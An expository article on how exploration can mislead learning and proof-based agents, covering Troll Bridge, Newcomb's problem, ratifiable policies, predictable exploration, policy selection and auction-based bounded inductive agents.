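A forced trial can correct an agent's false belief about an action only if the action has the same effects in the trial as when the agent chooses it for ordinary reasons. An environment that can distinguish exploratory actions from ordinary ones can respond differently to each. The agent then records every result correctly but still learns something false about the action's ordinary effects.

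### A bridge that is safe unless the agent is exploring

The standard example is Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as part of its exploration. In the version in *Musings on Exploration*, the agent gets 0.5 for staying put, 1 for crossing without exploring, and 0 for crossing while exploring.

Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent starts with an estimate of 0.4 for crossing. It explores in one round in ten, choosing at random between crossing and staying. Since it prefers to stay, it crosses only when exploring, which gives about 500 crossings in 10,000 rounds. Each is worth 0, so its estimate for crossing falls to 0. It earns about 4,750 units in all. If it had crossed whenever it wasn't exploring, it would have earned about 9,250.

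More exploration would only make this agent more certain that crossing is worthless. An agent that started with an estimate of 0.8 would probably do well, because it would cross deliberately, receive 1 and keep crossing. Its average reward for crossing would settle near 0.95, since about one crossing in 19 would be exploratory. But an unlucky exploratory crossing in the first round could permanently stop it from crossing deliberately.

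The troll has to know which crossings are exploratory. If the agent keeps its random draws private and its exploratory crossings look like any others, the troll must treat all crossings alike. A troll that could predict the agent's random number generator could identify the exploratory ones.

### Trolls for other exploration rules

*Musings on Exploration* argues that a troll can exploit almost any exploration rule. Some rules score each action by its expected reward plus the value of what the agent would learn from it. The troll can blow up the bridge whenever the learning value of crossing exceeds some threshold. Crossing becomes safe once the agent has learned enough to bring that value below the threshold, but by then its average reward for crossing is so low that it no longer crosses. A troll could use UCB's uncertainty bonus in a similar way. The post suggests that even a person might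 fail if the bridge blew up whenever they felt like trying something unusual.

The post names Thompson sampling as the only apparent exception. A commenter objected that Thompson sampling is vulnerable too, because it draws its estimates at random. The post's author replied that the original problem requires two separate reasons for crossing, either that crossing looks best or that an exploration step has occurred. Thompson sampling has only one rule, which is to take the action with the highest draw. But the author conceded that a troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever crossing isn't the agent's highest-ranked action.

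In this variant, suppose the agent knows that staying is worth 0.5 and has seen one crossing fail. Its distribution for crossing is Beta(1, 2), with an average of 1/3, so staying ranks higher. The draw for crossing still exceeds 0.5 with probability 1/4, in which case the agent crosses and the bridge blows up. Each failure halves the chance of another attempt, so after ten more failures it is 1 in 4,096. Thompson sampling therefore escapes a troll that watches for an exploration step, but not one that knows the agent's current estimates.

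### The logical version

The original problem was about agents that reason by proof. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents it without the troll, with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0. The paper challenges the proposal that an agent should trust the shortest proof about each action. Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, gives a fuller account in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

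In Demski's version, the agent reasons with a standard set of axioms for arithmetic. It looks for proofs about what each action yields and takes the action with the best proven result. Staying yields 0 and crossing yields 10, but the troll blows up the bridge, for a result of −10, if the agent crosses and the axioms are inconsistent, meaning that they can prove a contradiction. Almost every mathematician believes that the axioms are consistent, so the agent could safely cross. It refuses because of the following argument:

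1. Suppose that there is a proof that crossing yields −10, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent's program crosses only if it has also proved that crossing yields at least as much as staying.
3. These two proofs contradict each other, so the axioms are inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. A proof that crossing yields −10 would therefore make it true that crossing yields −10.

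The argument finishes by applying Löb's theorem, as in the five-and-ten problem. Because the agent can prove step 4, the theorem implies that it can also prove that crossing yields −10, so it doesn't cross.

Demski is troubled that the agent becomes certain the bridge would blow up, when it should only be unsure. Refusing to cross would be understandable on its own. An agent that relies on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

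A version with probabilities makes the mistake clearer. This agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, except that it takes any action to which it assigns a probability of zero. This exception is a form of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose that an explosion would lower the agent's utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing would raise it by 10. An agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it was almost sure that the bridge would explode. But this agent concludes, by a similar argument, that the bridge is certain to explode if it crosses, so it refuses to cross however small the loss would be.

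Experience doesn't protect an agent that reasons this way. Demski reports that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then find the proof and stop crossing. This agent eventually fails whatever it believed at first, whereas the epsilon-greedy agent's failure depended on its low starting estimate.

Both the chicken rule and forced exploration work against the agent in Troll Bridge. But dropping them would bring back the misleading proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common.

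### Whether the problem is fair

*Musings on Exploration* calls Troll Bridge unfair because the troll makes the results of randomized trials misleading, and such trials are one of the best ways to learn what causes what. The post argues that if an agent needs some assumption to perform well, nobody should demand that it perform well in an environment built to violate that assumption.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski agrees that a troll that punishes exploration can fool some ordinary reinforcement learners, depending on their initial beliefs. A harsher troll could also punish any crossing that wasn't backed by a history of successful crossings. No agent could then succeed, because its first successful crossing would require an earlier one. It would be sensible for an agent to learn to avoid this bridge.

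Demski thinks the logical version is different because the agent fails whatever its starting beliefs, although it could cross safely. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* wasn't sure that the agent's reasoning was wrong, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It can prove this only if its axioms are inconsistent, and then the bridge will blow up. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player considering a surprising move should work out what follows from it, without assuming that anyone who made it must be mad and would play badly afterwards. Otherwise the player may avoid the move only because it looks mad, and their own avoidance may be the only reason it looks that way.

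Demski also compares the agent to someone who refuses to smoke in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. Smoking would be evidence of the lesion, but refusing to smoke wouldn't remove it. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what you would expect if you learned you had taken it, seems to recommend refusing anyway. The agent at the bridge likewise treats crossing as evidence that its logic is broken.

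Demski proposes separating what the agent can deduce by assuming that it crosses from what it judges crossing would cause. Such agents usually treat these two estimates as one. With them separated, the agent acts on the second. Even if there were a proof that crossing yields −10, the agent might then cross because its second estimate was still 10. The troll has no reason to punish that, so step 3 of the argument fails and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

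Demski argues that the two estimates would still have to agree in real situations, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets on which it was sure to lose. Demski had not worked out a rule that keeps them equal in practice while letting them differ in the hypothetical case, and it isn't clear that every agent needs one. Demski accepts that a learning algorithm with good guarantees might handle Troll Bridge by discarding hypotheses that do badly there, although this wouldn't explain what the correct reasoning is.

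### Learning from actions nobody expected

A troll reacts to why an agent acts, but in many real environments the reaction depends on how people expect the agent to act. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. This experiment might show that careful driving prevents many accidents and makes journeys only slightly longer. But if the cars then always drive carefully, other drivers may learn this and cut in front of them more often, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The paper cites reports that human drivers already bully timid self-driving cars.

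The classic problem of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open box containing a small prize. A predictor has already put a large prize in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes always adds the small prize to whatever is in the closed box, but agents known to take only the closed box end up richer.

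In the version that Bell and colleagues study, the small prize is 5 and the large prize is 10. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not its random draws, and it fills the closed box with the same probability that the agent takes only that box. The table gives average rewards under three policies.

| Chance that the agent takes one box | Reward when it takes one | Reward when it takes both | Reward overall |
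|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 14.5 | 9.75 |

Taking both boxes gives 5 more reward than taking one under every policy. A learner that compares the results of its two actions will therefore take both boxes more and more often, and its overall reward will fall towards 5, whereas always taking one box would give it 10. Its trials correctly show what happens when it departs from its usual behaviour, but not what would happen if it changed that behaviour. Policy regret would reveal the loss because it accounts for the predictor's reaction.

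An agent that finds the closed box full may still not learn whether its choice affects what is in the box. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers prizes of 1 and 10 and an agent that believes its choice has no effect. If it takes one box and receives 10, it concludes that it would have received 11 by taking both. A rival hypothesis is that if the agent had taken both, the predictor would have left the closed box empty and the agent would have received 1. The agent never sees the result of the choice it didn't make, so it may keep its original belief forever. Eisenstat once defended such a belief as reasonable for an agent that suspects the predictor of rewarding exploration, the reverse of Troll Bridge.

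### What value-based learners converge to

Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly favour the one with the highest estimate, as Q-learning and Sarsa do. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy while continuing to explore, and its estimates become accurate, that policy must be "ratifiable". A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is the best available, given how the environment responds to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes.

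If the learner stops exploring, only the actions it still takes must be equally good, and it may be wrong about those it has abandoned. It could then settle on taking one box, the best policy in this problem, which continued exploration rules out.

A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In Death in Damascus, a man must choose between two cities. Death knows the man's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as he does. The man gets 10 if he survives and nothing otherwise. Always choosing the same city earns him 0, while tossing a fair coin earns 5 on average and is the only ratifiable policy. An epsilon-greedy learner can't settle on the coin toss because it always favours whichever city currently looks better.

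A softmax learner, which gives every action a probability that rises with its estimated value, can learn to mix its choices. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of the problem in which the best policy is to choose one city two thirds of the time. It reliably learned this policy as long as the randomness in its choices decreased slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-action problem in which a softmax learner almost surely never settles on a policy, because whenever it gets close to the only ratifiable one, its value estimates move it away again.

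Bell and colleagues found similar behaviour in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, when a win was worth 1 and a loss −10. The learners kept switching from one favourite move to another, favouring each for longer than the one before. Bell and colleagues believe that these learners never settle, but haven't proved it.

Most of this work covers simple learners with a separate estimate for each action. Bell and colleagues also think that most real environments respond only partly to an agent's policy, since much of what a car encounters, for example, depends on what it actually does. One possible remedy they mention is learning the value of a whole policy instead of the values of single actions.

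In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that compares whole policies and picks the one with the best guaranteed result. They gave it a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 1 and 10. The agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is when taking one box is the best policy. But the researchers had told it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

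In another of their tests, the rewards could react to the agent. The agent was given only the range of each arm's probability of returning a reward of 1, which was 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. It always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4, and would have done so even if the first arm gave higher rewards when tried. This protects it from an adversary that makes an arm look good until the agent relies on it. But if the first arm is better, the agent can lose up to 0.3 per round for as long as it plays.

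### Predictors with less computing power

In a harder variant from 2011, called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. Before choosing, the agent can work out exactly what the predictor has done. Whatever that was, taking both boxes adds the small prize, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't follow all of the agent's calculations, but it can predict this choice, so it leaves the closed box empty.

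Random exploration doesn't help the agent learn to take one box. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* points out that the predictor can't tell when the agent will explore. When the agent takes one box as an experiment, the predictor expected it to take both, so the box is empty.

Taking both boxes is arguably justified in versions of this problem based on proofs. A comment on *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* observes that the agent in these versions doesn't know that the predictor's logic is consistent, so it can't be sure that the predictions are reliable.

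The Prisoner's Dilemma raises the same difficulty with a second player in place of the predictor. Each player can cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the other player expects defection and defects too, an agent that cooperates as a random experiment gets 0 and doesn't learn how the other player would treat an agent known to cooperate.

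### Predictable exploration

In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski proposes that an agent still explore occasionally, but choose when and how with a pseudorandom source that other players can easily predict. A predictor in Newcomb's problem would then know when the agent was about to take one box as an experiment and would fill the box. The agent would find the large prize and learn that it pays to take one box predictably.

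Demski identifies two difficulties. First, the agent may be able to predict its own exploration too, which makes its estimates for untaken actions unreliable again. Second, other players may exploit what they foresee. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent who knows the agent will cooperate can defect and get a payoff of 5, so the agent would learn to defect.

Demski suggests dealing with the second difficulty by exploring over policies instead of actions. One policy, called NicerBot, estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate and cooperates with a slightly higher probability. If it matched the estimate exactly and the estimate was right, a player who always cooperated against it would get 3 per round, and one who always defected would get 1. The other player therefore has a reason to cooperate. The small extra probability helps two NicerBots reach full cooperation, because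 each keeps cooperating slightly more often than it expects the other to.

An agent that predictably tried NicerBot from time to time might find that other agents cooperated, and then adopt NicerBot permanently. Demski admits that this may not work, since some agents based on logical inductors would defect against NicerBot anyway. A shrewd opponent might also exploit the agent's exploration, defecting until the agent tried a more generous policy and so teaching it to give more away.

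Demski's solution to the first difficulty is to make the decision from an earlier state of belief. A logical inductor's beliefs improve as it runs for longer. The agent would run it briefly, use these early beliefs to choose a policy, and then run it for much longer and let the policy determine how to use the later beliefs. The agent can't predict its own exploration at the early stage, so its estimates remain sound, but others who compute for longer can predict it.

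In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski argues that policy selection solves Agent Simulates Predictor. The predictor has enough time to repeat the agent's early calculation, so it knows which policy the agent has chosen. The agent learns that the box will be full if its policy is to take only that box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that box, the agent can take both boxes almost 5% of the time. With prizes of 1 and 10, that would raise its average from 10 to nearly 10.05.

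Demski nevertheless calls the method a "dirty trick", because it depends on choosing the right moment. The agent's beliefs are still erratic if it decides too early, and if it decides too late, it already knows what the predictor did and again prefers to take both boxes. Demski has no general rule for choosing that moment. The method also fails on Troll Bridge, because even the early beliefs eventually take the troublesome proof into account.

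A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* connected these problems with games such as matching pennies. Random exploration makes an agent harder to predict in every situation, which helps in such games but prevents a potential partner from relying on it. The commenter's ideal agent would predictably choose a policy that is predictable only where that helps. This agent would still face Demski's first difficulty, because it would need to know the results of each policy before it had tried them all.

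### Experiments that never take place

An accurate predictor can also prevent an experiment from happening. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone after seeing it full.

Suppose the agent explores by a variant of the chicken rule, under which it takes a different action whenever it is too sure which action it will take. Each time it sees that the large box is full, it takes only that box, because a perfect predictor wouldn't have filled it otherwise. The agent therefore becomes more confident that it takes one box when the large box is full. Once its confidence crosses the limit, the rule would make it take both boxes the next time it saw a full one. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so the agent never carries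 out the exploratory action. Because the agent now sees only empty large boxes, it gets no new evidence about what it does with full ones. Its confidence stays above the limit, and it loses the large prize in every later round.

*Stuck exploration* describes a similar trap. A driver finds an agent stranded in the desert and offers it a lift only if the driver predicts that it will pay on reaching town. The situation repeats, and being left behind is very harmful to the agent but not fatal. If the agent decides to experiment by refusing to pay the next time it is in town, a driver who predicts perfectly never takes it there. The agent never gets to carry out the experiment, so its plan to refuse stays in place and it is left behind every round.

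The post suggests scheduling experiments by time, so that a planned refusal expires whether or not the agent reaches town. The agent is then no longer stuck, but it still never sees what happens when it refuses, because it reaches town only when it is going to pay. It might notice this pattern and infer that someone is predicting its behaviour, but only if it can conceive of its own decisions as predictable by others.

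### Judging claims by the rewards they deliver

In the theory of bounded inductive rationality by Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent must keep testing hypotheses that predict more reward than the agent expects to get. The theory defines only the reward the agent receives, so it avoids the question of what an untaken action would have yielded.

Such an agent can be built with an auction among hypotheses. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the amount of money it has. The winner determines the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that predicts too much reward loses money until it can no longer win. Each hypothesis also receives small payments over time, so one that had bad luck early can bid again.

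In one example, an offer reacts to the agent's choice. The first option always pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 if it chooses the second. Whenever the agent chooses the first, the second would have paid 1, so its ordinary regret grows by 0.5 per round. But an agent that takes the second option for this reason gets 0. Under the auction, a hypothesis that predicts 0.5 from the first option is always correct. A hypothesis that predicts more from the second loses money each time it is tested, so the agent learns to take the first option almost every time.

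A learner could limit its regret here by choosing at random, as long as the environment couldn't predict its choices. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require low regret, because achieving it can mean giving up reward.

Their agent also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees its actual choice. A hypothesis that promises the large prize for taking one box is then right every time the agent tests it. If the predictor knew only the agent's usual behaviour, it would leave the box empty during a test, and the hypothesis would fail. The auction needs no random draws, so a predictor with the agent's program and enough computing power could foresee the tests too. This gives the agent some of what Demski wanted from predictable exploration.

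Every choice in the auction also tests the winning hypothesis, so a troll has no separate exploration step to detect. A troll could still react to something else, such as how often that hypothesis has won before.

When two such agents play each other, they can settle close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes near-constant cooperation, even though each agent optimizes only for its reward in the current round. Standard methods that minimize regret end up defecting. However, the theorem shows only that some pairs of these agents cooperate, not that all pairs do.

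These results describe what happens in the long run and don't establish how many rounds the agent needs. The agent also needs somewhat more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the theory can help anyone build better real systems.
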